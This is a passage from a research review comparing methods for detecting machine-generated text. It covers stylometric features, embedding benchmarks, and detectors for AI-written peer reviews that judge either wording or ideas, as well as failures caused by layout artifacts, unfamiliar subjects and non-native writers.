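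The base models, which had only been trained to predict text, came closest to human style, and the base version of Llama 3.1 was the closest of all. Versions trained to follow instructions were usually further from it, and newer or larger models were not reliably closer. ChatGPT's long default instructions changed GPT-3.5's style so much that its text resembled GPT-4's more than the text it wrote with a short prompt. Temperature had no systematic effect, in line with its small effect in GEN.

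These results suggest that the shared habits come largely from later training rather than from language modelling itself. The evidence on base models is limited, though, because the study included only a few, and some produced no usable text in Czech.

The shifts were much larger in Czech, where the best model had an overall score of about 40, roughly as bad as the worst models in English. But the scores aren't strictly comparable across languages, because they are measured in standard errors, which shrink as the number of texts grows. The same difference in style therefore produces a higher score in a larger collection. A score of 40 equals two standard deviations with 400 texts, but only one with 1,600. If the Czech collection had more texts than the English one, that would account for part of the gap.

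The direction of the shift also depends on the register. According to *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), every tested model wrote conversation that was less involved (less personal and interactive) than real conversation, which agrees with the shift Milička and colleagues found. But nearly all the models wrote academic prose that was more narrative than the human equivalent, while some wrote creative texts that were less narrative. Generated how-to guides and creative writing also tended to be less persuasive than human ones. A detector that treated low narrative as a sign of generated text would therefore fail on academic prose.

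Generated text seems to vary less than human text. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) summarises recent studies in which generated texts clustered tightly and used a limited range of constructions, while human texts varied from person to person. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) cites work that found models tend to use certain constructions and so do poorly with styles that don't use them.

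Grammar also separates groups of people. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have used Biber's features to tell experts from novices as well as people from generators. This makes the features harder to interpret, because an unusual rate of passives might come from a generator or from a student who has learned to write like a scientist.

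Some of the evidence is narrow. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) used 20 of Biber's features to test only one model with two kinds of prompt, and it makes no claim about language models in general.

### The same vectors on both tasks

Few of the studies so far apply the same method to both human authors and generated text. *STEB* does, comparing 40 ways of turning a text into a vector, from counts of function words to large neural networks, on 96 datasets. Its tests cover authorship verification, finding other texts by the same author, and detecting generated text, along with grammar, genre, dialect and other aspects of style.

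The benchmark reports AUROC for verification and mean reciprocal rank for finding an author's other texts. For detection, a program clusters the texts by their vectors, without labelled examples. The benchmark scores these clusters with the V-measure, which is 100 if each cluster matches one author exactly and 0 if the clusters are unrelated to authorship.

The table multiplies all scores by 100. The easy and hard columns come from PAN tests of whether neighbouring passages have the same author:

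| Vector | Verification, easy | Verification, hard | Finding an author's texts | Standard detection | Detection after evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 86.8 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 75.0 |
| STAR | 88.4 | 58.3 | 67.0 | 22.8 | 100.0 |
| CISR | 79.4 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 22.8 | 64.3 |
| StyleDistance | 75.5 | 62.2 | 49.6 | 30.1 | 70.1 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 77.7 | 55.9 | 63.2 | 36.0 | 100.0 |
| Jina (meaning) | 88.8 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
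| Function words | 68.4 | 52.3 | 43.1 | 14.3 | 5.2 |
| Character, word and tag n-grams | 77.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Surface and grammar counts | 77.3 | 46.6 | 39.5 | 24.1 | 0.9 |
| Biber features | 71.1 | 52.3 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 3.2 |

Miralles-González and colleagues found that, on PAN's tests, vectors that retain content, such as LUAR and STAR, did well where subject correlated with author. On the hard pairs, CISR did best and StyleDistance came second. The main text of *STEB* says these pairs share no content, while its appendix says that topics overlap more as the tests get harder. In either case, subject no longer helps to tell whether two passages have the same author.

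The two tasks differ most clearly for Jina, an embedding designed to capture meaning. It came within a tenth of a point of the best score on easy verification, did worse than guessing on the hard pairs and nearly failed at detection. Other embeddings of meaning showed much the same pattern. A text's subject can reveal which person wrote it, but it barely helped sort texts by generator. That makes sense, because the generators in such datasets usually write about the same subjects as the people.

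The Biber features showed the opposite pattern, ranking 14th of 40 on standard detection but last at finding an author's texts. They may separate kinds of writing better than they separate individual authors. Scaling could also have affected these ranks, because there is no mention in the benchmark of putting the hand-made features on a common scale.

DeBERTa, a general language encoder with no training on authorship, scored highest on standard detection. *STEB* attributes this to how DeBERTa's third version was trained. One network filled gaps in human text with plausible words, and DeBERTa learned to spot the replacements. *STEB* treats this task as, in effect, the detection of generated text.

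The explanation is plausible, but other results suggest that it is incomplete. The smaller DeBERTa had the same kind of training but scored 29.6, slightly below StyleDistance. ModernBERT, another general encoder in the comparison, scored 26.4, above both STAR and CISR. A comparison with the first version of DeBERTa, which lacked this training step, would be a fairer test. Ai and colleagues used that version on TuringBench, but it isn't among the 40.

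### What the detection scores measure

Standard detection in this benchmark has the same weakness as the average distance in TuringBench. The program must put each generator in its own cluster, and human text is one class among many. Ten of the datasets have 28 classes, so only 27 of the 378 pairs of classes in each involve human text.

A vector that perfectly separates human text from generated text can still get a very low V-measure if it doesn't separate the generators from one another. Suppose there are one human class and four generators, all equally large. If the human texts filled one cluster and the generated texts were spread evenly over the other four, the V-measure would be 31. With 27 generators, it would be about 5. DeBERTa's lead may therefore mostly reflect an ability to distinguish generators from one another.

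Generators can be told apart in other ways. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a neural network identified, with 95.4% accuracy, which of five models had written a piece of program code.

The evasion tests compare equal numbers of human and generated texts. The generated texts had been paraphrased, altered or produced with prompts meant to defeat detectors. DeBERTa and STAR separated the two classes perfectly, while several other vectors scored almost zero. There are only three such datasets, with 400 texts each. These extreme scores may come from one conspicuous difference, such as formatting, that dominates some vectors and barely affects others.

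Clustering also reflects the largest differences between vectors and can miss other information they contain. In clustering, n-grams scored 12.8 on standard detection, yet trigrams did well on TuringBench, and word frequencies did well in PAN's simple detector. Both of those methods learned from labelled examples which n-grams or words to weight. The low clustering score therefore shows that the signal from vocabulary is small compared with differences in subject, not that vocabulary is useless for detection.

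No vector in *STEB* was best overall. LUAR and STAR did almost equally well on a score that reflects the datasets researchers commonly use. StyleDistance led on a score based on a definition of style, partly because it had trained on some of the same datasets. Without those datasets, its lead over CISR on content independence shrinks to about two points. Rankings can also depend on details of the test. On verification in Dutch, Greek and Spanish, a multilingual embedding rose from fourth to first of five when the researchers truncated long texts instead of averaging over their parts. All the detection datasets that count towards these results are in English, so we can't tell from them whether the larger shifts found in Czech make generated text easier to detect in that language.

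### Signals for one task or both

A feature separates human authors when people differ widely on it and each person is consistent. It separates generated text when generators' values fall outside the human range. A feature can meet one requirement without the other. Suppose people average between 3 and 9 commas per hundred words and a generator averages 6. The comma rate helps to tell people apart but can't identify the generator, because many people use commas at a similar rate. Suppose also that people's lexical diversity lies between 0.50 and 0.54, and the generator's is 0.60. Lexical diversity would then identify the generator but hardly distinguish one person from another.

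The real results partly fit this account. Vocabulary richness is a poor guide to human authorship, as Stamatatos warned, but it was the most stable sign of generated text in GEN. Subject is often a good guide to human authorship but worked badly for generated text, where the prompt sets the subject. Early generators may have been an exception, if their text did drift toward different subjects.

Style embeddings have the strongest evidence for separating both human authors and generated text. LUAR and StyleDistance were not trained to detect generated text, but both did comparatively well at it. EAVAE's style vector also worked with only five samples from a generator. Grammar is useful for both tasks too, but the evidence is stronger for separating groups of writers than individuals.

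Function words, content words and character n-grams are harder to rank. GEN doesn't include their individual frequencies, Ai's distances mostly compare generators, and the clustering scores depend on what dominates a vector. The newest generators in these studies, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, are small models that others have since surpassed, so any ranking of features may already be out of date.

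One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would ask several dozen people to write on the same set of titles, several each, and give those titles to old and new generators. They would cut every text to the same length, remove function words from the content features and put all the features on a common scale. For each of the four feature families, they would report one AUROC for telling people apart, one for telling generators apart and one for telling people from generators. For the third test, they would use people and generators not included in training. A family that scored well on the first and third tests would be useful for separating both human authors and generated text. If content features did well on the third test even though everyone had the same titles, generators would have a recognisable vocabulary of their own, regardless of topic.

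## Whether detectors should look at wording or at ideas

A language model can supply a text's ideas, its wording or both, and rules on the use of AI often treat these differently. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoNUTS*, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) lets people who review papers for its conferences use a model to polish their language, but not to generate the substance of a review. This gives four cases:

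| Ideas | Wording | Example | Under ACL's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's | Reviewer's | The reviewer works unaided | Allowed |
| Reviewer's | Model's | A model polishes the reviewer's draft | Allowed |
| Model's | Model's | A model writes the review from the paper | Forbidden |
| Model's | Reworded | Someone has a second model disguise that review | Forbidden |

A detector for this rule should flag the last two cases but not the first two. If it responds to a model's wording, it will wrongly flag the polished review and may miss the disguised one. A teacher who forbids all use of AI needs a different detector, because an AI-polished essay also breaks that teacher's rule.

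### What detectors flag in peer reviews

Chen and colleagues built a collection of 315,535 reviews covering six ways of working, which they sorted into three classes by who supplied the content:

| Class | How the review came about | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A person wrote it in 2022 or earlier | 35,060 |
| Human | A model translated such a review into Chinese and back | 35,060 |
| Human | A model polished such a review | 35,060 |
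| Mixed | A model trimmed a human review and added points | 105,180 |
| AI | A model wrote it from the paper | 60,175 |
| AI | A second model paraphrased a generated review | 45,000 |

They then ran existing detectors on a test portion. Fast-DetectGPT measures how much more probable a text's words are, according to a language model, than the alternatives. Binoculars divides how surprising a model finds the text by how far two related models' predictions diverge. LLM-DetectAIve is a trained classifier with separate categories for polished human text and disguised generated text. CoCoDet is Chen and colleagues' own detector. The table gives the share of reviews that each one called AI:

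| Detector | Human content | Mixed | AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53.1% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Binoculars | 15.9% | 67.0% | 74.3% |
| Binoculars, stricter cut-off | 3.3% | 34.8% | 49.8% |
| LLM-DetectAIve | 3.9% | 33.9% | 83.5% |
| CoCoDet | 1.3% | – | 96.9% |

A model had translated or polished two thirds of the human-content reviews. If Fast-DetectGPT made no mistakes on the untouched third, it must have flagged about 80% of the translated or polished reviews, all of which ACL would allow. Binoculars wrongly flagged fewer reviews, but with the stricter cut-off it missed half of the reviews that ACL forbids.

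Asking a language model to judge the substance worked badly. The best of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 of 59% over the three classes after seeing one example of each. Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning of two of the others often cited polished transitions and formulaic phrases, despite the instruction to ignore style.

### Whether CoCoDet responds to ideas

CoCoDet learns four tasks at once. Its main task is to sort reviews into the three classes. It also learns to name the source of the content, the source of the style and the way of working. If Qwen3 wrote a review and Gemini polished it, the right answers are Qwen3 for content and Gemini for style. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors:

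total loss = class loss + 0.4 × content-source loss + 0.4 × style-source loss + 0.2 × way-of-working loss

The class loss uses a wider margin between human and AI text than between either and mixed text, because confusing human with AI text has the worst consequences. Chen and colleagues reason that human and AI texts contain different knowledge and include different details, so a network trained to identify both sources should learn to distinguish content from style.

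The results are weak evidence that CoCoDet relies on ideas. Removing either the content task or the style task lowered its average F1 from 98.2% to about 97.8%. The CoCoDet paper takes this to mean that learning either task helps the network infer the other. But the tasks were removed only one at a time, and the result would look the same if CoCoDet relied on cues that have little to do with ideas.

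The benchmark contains several such cues. CoCoDet was trained on 80% of the collection and tested on reviews from the same models and prompts. One prompt was used to polish human reviews and another to make generated reviews sound "more natural and human-written", so traces of the prompt could reveal the class. Some generated reviews discuss papers from a 2024 conference, but no human review is later than 2022.

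Chen and colleagues don't mention keeping versions of the same review together, so the random split may also have put some in the training set and others in the test set. Judging by the counts, each human review seems to have one translated and one polished version. If each text had an independent 80% chance of landing in the training set, a test review with human content would have a 96% chance of having at least one of its other two versions in the training set.

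In one check outside the benchmark, CoCoDet reported no AI content in conference reviews from just before ChatGPT's release. This suggests a low false positive rate on reviews written without AI, but the check included no polished or disguised text.

In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) tested how much a detector of this kind depends on wording. They labelled sentences by whether the point came from the reviewer, a model or both. GPT-4o then rewrote the model-written test sentences in two steps, first removing stylistic cues such as hedges and then reducing each sentence to a plain statement. On reviews by GPT-4o, the F1 of their detector, InsightShield, fell from 94% to 79% and then to 67%. A competing detector that separates a text's creator from its editor fell from 86% to 66%.

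Much of the apparent ability to recognise ideas therefore came from wording, though the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The second rewriting also removed recommendations and comparisons, which are arguably part of a reviewer's point. But Zou and colleagues left the human-written sentences unchanged, so some contrast in wording remained.

Their data also cast doubt on the assumption that polishing leaves content unchanged. GPT-4o judged that 5.5% to 8.8% of sentences in polished reviews, depending on the model, made a point with no basis in the reviewer's original. CoCoNUTS counts all polished reviews as purely human content.

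### Separate scores for ideas and wording

In *Decoupling Content and Expression*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to simplify each text while keeping its meaning. A detector such as Fast-DetectGPT then scores both the original and the simplified version, and a small classifier uses the two scores. Because GPT-4o words all the simplified versions, differences between them should come mostly from the ideas.

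Invented scores for the four cases show why one number may not be enough:

| Text | Simplified version | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Human, polished | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Generated | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Generated, reworded | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Any cut-off on the original's score that is low enough to catch the reworded text also flags the polished one. A cut-off of 0.5 on the simplified version's score classifies all four texts correctly under ACL's rule.

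Real scores overlap much more. Bao and colleagues tested the method on HART, a collection with equal numbers of texts from the four cases. These are the AUROCs for English essays, paper introductions, stories and news, using Fast-DetectGPT:

| What the detector should catch | Original only | Simplified only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of a model | 0.778 | 0.730 | 0.843 |
| A model's ideas, reworded or not | 0.711 | 0.798 | 0.855 |
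| A model's ideas in its own wording | 0.862 | 0.738 | 0.876 |

The middle row corresponds to ACL's rule and is the only one where the simplified version beat the original. Using both gave the best result in every row. On RAID, a separate collection that includes deliberate attempts to fool detectors, using both scores raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.807 to 0.886.

Even so, with both scores the method caught only 59% of texts with a model's ideas at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 47% using the original text's score alone. The two scores are also less separate than the paper's title suggests. Bao and colleagues tried replacing a text's ideas to isolate its wording, but the unaltered original measured wording better, so they used that. Their later paper, *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026), adds a third score for a version that keeps the expression and weakens the content.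 This method did much better than a one-score detector on disguised text, but they acknowledge the separation is still imperfect. For example, a template with blanks for people and places keeps the original's verbs.

### Detection from an outline

Withholding the wording is a cleaner way to test whether ideas are enough. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) had language models turn a million web documents into outlines, in which each item gives a passage's role, such as "evidence" or "rebuttal", and a short description of what it says. One of these models then paraphrased the outlines to remove phrases copied from the documents. The researchers trained one detector, IdeaLens, on the outlines and another, ProseLens, on the full texts of the same documents. Both used the same labels, which came from the commercial detector Pangram.

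Any difference between the twins must therefore come from the outlines. The table shows the share of texts that each detector called AI, averaged over several collections except in the last row:

| Ideas | Wording | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Human | Reworded by a model | 5.3% | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| Model's | Model's | 91.1% | 98.9% | 97.3% |
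| Model's | Human (50 stories) | 68% | 0% | 8% |

For the last row, 17 computer scientists wrote stories from outlines of generated stories, without seeing the generated text. This is the hardest test of the claim, because none of the model's wording remains. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (54% to 79%), and the writers also added their own ideas. Of the 16 stories that IdeaLens classified as human, 12 had fantasy or speculative elements.

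Rajendhran and colleagues also had models write documents from increasingly detailed human plans. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents when the prompt gave only the topic and 7% when it gave a full outline, while Pangram still flagged 92% with the full outline. When the plans came from a model, IdeaLens flagged over 96% at every level of detail. The fall to 7% is less impressive than it looks because the fullest prompt was an outline of the same kind that IdeaLens takes as input, so a text that follows it closely should produce nearly the same outline. Reviewers who give a model three rough notes might be flagged more often.

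IdeaLens caught between 51% and 79% of stories by four newer models, compared with 97% of those by older models. Its outlines also vary from run to run, which can change the verdict. Over five runs, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of randomly chosen documents but for only about half of those near the cut-off. A writer whose document falls near the cut-off could therefore be accused or cleared depending on the run.

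### What editing does to style

The edited part of GEN shows that measures of style have some use for a rule like ACL's, though the evidence so far might suggest otherwise. Three models edited 980 human texts under 31 instructions, from correcting grammar to adding detail, with three target amounts of change for each instruction. This produced 273,420 edited texts.

Shan and colleagues measured how each of their 14 style features changed between the original and the edited version:

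d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

The share of content words fell sharply by this measure (d = −3.10). Lexical diversity rose slightly (d = 0.24) and entropy fell slightly (d = −0.28), whereas both are much higher in generated text than in human text. Editing therefore leaves a different pattern from generation, not just a weaker one. The results also varied by editor, and GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy (d = 0.44) although it fell on average.

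A d of −3.10 means that the share of content words fell very consistently, but not necessarily by much. If the share usually fell by about 3 percentage points, give or take 1, d would be about −3 even if human texts ranged from 45% to 65%. A detector has only the edited text, so it can't distinguish a small fall caused by editing from a writer's habit of using fewer content words.

That may explain why the style features did poorly at recognising editing. Shan and colleagues compared them with a neural detector from Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*. As the abstract of *EditLens* explains, its training starts from human texts and their edited versions. Similarity measures estimate how much a model changed each text, and the detector learns to predict that amount. Thai and colleagues report an F1 of 90.4% for sorting texts into human, AI and mixed. On GEN, the AUROCs were:

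| Comparison | 14 style features | EditLens | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generated | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edited and generated | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Human and edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The style features were better at separating edited text from generated text, and EditLens was better at separating edited text from human text. A teacher who bans all assistance would therefore do better with EditLens. A conference that allows polishing mainly needs to separate edited text from generated text. The style features, which are 14 counts that don't measure a text's ideas, did this almost perfectly.

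But GEN contains no generated text that someone has reworded, so it leaves out ACL's fourth case. Rewording a generated review might change its diversity and entropy enough to hide that it was generated. Some of the edits also added detail, so the ideas in those texts weren't entirely human.

The amount of editing does not show where the ideas came from. A heavy paraphrase can change nearly every word without changing any ideas, and a single added sentence can contain the main criticism. *MixDetect* (2026) scores editing word by word and separates its scope from its intensity, which at least shows where a model changed the text. Its overall scores have rank correlations above 0.9 with those from EditLens.

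### The case for each

Supporters of wording can point out that it is more accurate evidence when one source supplied both the words and the ideas. ProseLens caught 98.9% of fully generated texts and IdeaLens 91.1%, at almost the same false positive rate. A detector based on ideas usually needs another model to summarise or simplify the text, which adds cost and a further source of error. Wording is also the relevant evidence where a rule forbids all assistance.

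They can also argue that ideas are a risky basis for an accusation. GPT-4o sorted the points in Zou and colleagues' reviews by where they came from:

| Source of the point | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, needing no access to the paper | 18.0% | 44.5% |
| Stated in the paper | 21.9% | 38.6% |
| Inferred from the paper's evidence | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Outside knowledge | 28.0% | 2.7% |
| The reviewer's own judgement | 28.9% | 11.1% |

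Points of the first two kinds made up 83% of the models' points but also 40% of the people's. Such a point gives odds of only about 2 to 1 that a model wrote it, while a point that relies on outside knowledge gives odds of about 10 to 1 that a person did. On these figures, ideas are better evidence that a reviewer is a person than that a reviewer is a model. A tired or inexperienced reviewer who asks for more baselines and a clearer introduction could look much like a model.

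Those who prefer detectors based on ideas reply that many rules concern substance, and that paraphrasing disguises style far more than content, as Wang and Luo found with peer reviews. A detector based on wording therefore flags reviewers who openly have a model fix their English and misses those who disguise a generated review. A detector based on ideas would plausibly help people writing in a second language, but this is poorly tested. In Bao and colleagues' test with such writers, scoring the simplified text raised the AUROC only from 0.497 to 0.521, so neither version did much better than guessing.

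A newspaper dispute shows why it matters whether detectors look at wording or ideas. In August 2026 Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely generated, and he replied that of course he had used AI. Paul Gigot, the editor of the opinion pages, defended the article because the argument was Druckenmiller's own. IdeaLens classified the article's ideas as AI-generated too, but Rajendhran and colleagues stress that a prediction, unlike chat logs or earlier drafts, is not direct evidence of how someone wrote a text.

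An experiment could test whether a detector responds to ideas by changing the ideas and the wording separately, but it could not decide which rule a journal or school should have. Reviewers would review new papers without assistance, and a model would review the same papers. A second model would then reword both sets of reviews with the same prompt, and people would rewrite both sets in their own words. All versions would have similar lengths, and no detector would have trained on these papers or models.

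If a detector responds to ideas, its score should change little when only the wording changes and a lot when only the ideas change. Running 14 style features, EditLens, CoCoDet and IdeaLens on the same texts would also show whether simple counts still work on disguised reviews. Human rewriting would be the hardest part to make realistic. Zou and colleagues left human-edited AI reviews out of their data partly because people may edit differently when they know their edits will be examined.

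## Where detectors fail and which features are responsible

A text that a detector misjudges usually differs from the detector's training texts in several ways, so researchers can rarely tell from a single mistake which difference caused it. They learn more by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. They have isolated layout very well and a writer's command of English fairly well, but subject only roughly. Some of these changes mainly cause detectors to miss generated text, while others mainly cause them to flag human writing as generated.

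### Layout

Character n-grams record spaces and line breaks, and many neural networks also receive them as input. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten collections of scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews that researchers use to evaluate detectors. They trained a logistic regression classifier on 27 superficial features that don't depend on which words a text contains, such as word length, lexical diversity and the rates of punctuation marks, capitals and line breaks. The classifier's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for human and generated texts, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997.

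A collection can produce a high score of this kind without being faulty. Many of the 27 are ordinary style features, and Shan and colleagues detected generated text well with only 14 of those. In three of the collections, layout was hardly better than guessing (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55), and the classifier relied mainly on a real difference in word length.

In three other collections, all of preprint abstracts, the human texts kept the line breaks of their source files, while the generated ones mostly came in long unbroken blocks. Four features of layout and typography were enough to separate the two with an AUROC of 0.943 to 0.997. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave every text the same layout, the full classifier's macro-F1 on these three collections fell from at least 0.95 to about 0.74. On the other seven collections it fell by less than 0.03.

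Neural networks can learn the same shortcut, depending on how they divide text into tokens. RoBERTa's tokens preserve line breaks and DeBERTa's do not. These are the macro-F1 scores on the three collections of preprint abstracts:

| Collection | 27 superficial features | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval 2024 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING 2025 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

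RoBERTa scored far higher than DeBERTa in these tests, but on four collections without the difference in layout, the same RoBERTa detectors had a macro-F1 of 0.333. A detector gets that score by giving every text the same label when half the texts are human and half are generated, because F1 is 0.667 for one class and zero for the other. A published accuracy of 99% can therefore result from how researchers gathered the texts and give almost no indication of how the detector will perform on other collections.

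Detectors trained on other texts can have the same weakness. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave generated abstracts the layout typical of human ones without changing a word, and as a control they also applied the layout typical of generated ones. One detector they tested was trained on HC3, a collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT. The human layout reversed 42–58% of this detector's correct decisions, after the effect of the control is subtracted. The paper's abstract gives 20–27%, but those figures match the average fall in the detector's score in the results (0.20 to 0.27). That average covers all the generated abstracts, including the majority that the detector had missed before the layout was changed.

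The figure was 23% to 35% for a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model. The average score of RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model, hardly changed.

Another collection provides a convincing check because its generated texts had line breaks and its human texts did not, and the effect on the HC3 detector was also reversed. Giving human texts the layout of generated ones changed at most 2% of correct decisions for any detector, so this weakness causes detectors to miss generated text but rarely to label human text as generated.

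### Subject

Detectors can also mistake human text for generated text when the subject is unfamiliar. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa on nine of the ten domains in MAGE, a collection that includes news, reviews and stories, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every domain. The average AUROC was 0.934, close to the 0.982 it reached when trained on all ten. Yet the detector gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95 of being generated.

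AUROC can hide this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose five human texts score 0.10, 0.30, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, and five generated texts all score 0.99. Every generated text outranks every human one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But a cut-off of either 0.5 or 0.95 wrongly flags three of the five human texts. A cut-off of 0.985 would flag none of them, but nobody could know that without human texts from the new domain.

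The share of generated texts detected at a false positive rate of 1% is a more revealing measure, and it fell from 80.1% on familiar domains to 58.8% on new ones. Even the 58.8% overstates the detector's performance, because the calculation sets the cut-off using human texts from the new domain. The gap between this measure and AUROC can be much wider. Shen and colleagues trained a detector on the MIRAGE collection and tested it on another, FAID. Its AUROC was 0.920, but it detected only 4.2% of generated texts at the 1% false positive rate.

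When the detector was confident but wrong on MAGE, it had nearly always labeled a human text as generated. It gave 99.4% of the 10,000 texts a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and 69% of those classifications were correct. About 3,100 were wrong, and 3,019 of those were human texts.

The experiment can't show which family of features was responsible. MAGE's domains differ in genre and source as well as subject, and the network could have relied on vocabulary, grammar or both. Topic leakage between domains would, if anything, have made the test easier.

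Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, looked for the words behind such errors. They trained two versions of RoBERTa, one on an extended version of HC3 and the other on a broader mixture of Reddit posts, web text and answers to questions:

| Training texts | Test texts | Human texts flagged | Generated texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 Plus | News | 43.4% | 99.7% |
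| Broader mixture | News | 0.08% | 47.8% |
| Broader mixture | Wikipedia introductions | 17.0% | 87.2% |

With the broader mixture, the detector ranked the news articles almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), but over half of the generated ones scored below the cut-off of 0.5, so it missed them. On Wikipedia the same cut-off was too low, and 339 of 2,000 human introductions scored above it. False positives depend only on the human texts, so the difference in false positives can't be due to the two tests using text generated by different models.

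Morloher and colleagues used SHAP, which compares a model's output with and without parts of the text, to estimate how much each word contributed to a score. In one wrongly flagged Wikipedia article, "John", "original" and "an" helped push the score towards "generated". The researchers take this as a sign that the detector associates formal, factual prose with language models. The evidence is thin, because it comes from individual articles and each of these words moved the score by only about 0.015. They also suggest that Wikipedia's prose is unusually even, but they did not measure this. In a generated news article that the detector missed, the names of people and places pushed the score towards "human", so names do not always have the same effect.

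Their evidence on generated news is stronger because it combines results from 50 correctly detected articles. The words that contributed most to detection included "if", "interested" and "questions", which came from closing offers of help or further information. These words reflect how chatbots tend to write more than what the articles are about. The detector might also flag a human-written community newsletter that ends by inviting questions.

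### Methods described as independent of topic

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by ignoring the words themselves. WaveDetect, which Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe in *WAVEDETECT*, records how probable a language model finds each successive token. It treats these probabilities as a signal, like a sound recording, and uses a wavelet transform to separate quick fluctuations from slow ones. A neural network then classifies the resulting pattern. The paper calls the patterns "topic-agnostic" because the method worked on medical and legal texts that were absent from its training. These are the AUROCs:

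| Detector | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.209 | 0.623 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.501 | 0.349 |
| Binoculars | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| WaveDetect, smaller training set | 0.808 | 0.845 |
| WaveDetect, full training set | 0.959 | 0.954 |

RADAR did much worse than guessing on the medical texts, so whatever features it associated with generated text were more common in the human-written ones.

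The wavelets may not be the main reason for WaveDetect's impressive result. When trained on the smaller set, which left out texts altered to mislead detectors, WaveDetect did worse than Binoculars. Word probabilities also depend on subject, since a general language model assigns a low probability to the name of a rare drug whoever wrote it. The paper gives no detection rate at a low false positive rate for the medical and legal texts. On familiar domains, WaveDetect had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 54.7% of generated texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The training texts also came from old generators, and its average AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.82 on later ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

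A change of discipline also makes it harder to tell generators apart. In *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), RoBERTa classified each text as human or as the output of one of five models. Its F1 on scientific and technical texts was 0.883 when it was trained on the same disciplines, but 0.674 when it was trained on the humanities. The five models only polished passages written by humans, so the subject matter was human throughout.

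### Writers whom detectors accuse

Concern about bias in detectors began with a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. Seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as machine-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays (*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, 2025).

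The likely cause was a limited vocabulary, which makes the next word easier to predict. The essays that all seven detectors flagged were more predictable to a language model (had lower perplexity) than the rest. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays also led detectors to flag more of them. This is better evidence that vocabulary matters than the comparison between the two groups, because their essays differed in more than the writers' first language.

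Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, had a way to keep the writer and the ideas constant. They obtained 135,389 documents by non-native writers from an editing service, each with the version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. About 105,000 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022, so the researchers treated any "generated" verdict on those as false. They ran 13 detectors, including these:

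| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE's detector | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same corrections made Fast-DetectGPT flag more documents and MAGE's detector flag fewer. For most detectors, heavier editing tended to come with larger score changes, though the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation. Wording therefore affects whether a writer is falsely accused, even when the author and ideas stay the same, but polished English doesn't protect a writer from every detector.

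The rates are less reliable than the changes in them. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 throughout, and some of the simplest methods flagged all or nearly all of the documents. The figures for RADAR and the GPT-2 detector are also hard to reconcile with Voznyuk and Grabovoy's tests, in which both correctly identified more than 95% of human scientific texts as human. The two studies used different documents, and over a third of the editing service's were for admissions, which could explain the gap. But a gap this large could also mean that the conversion reversed the scale for these two detectors, in which case the direction of their changes would be wrong too.

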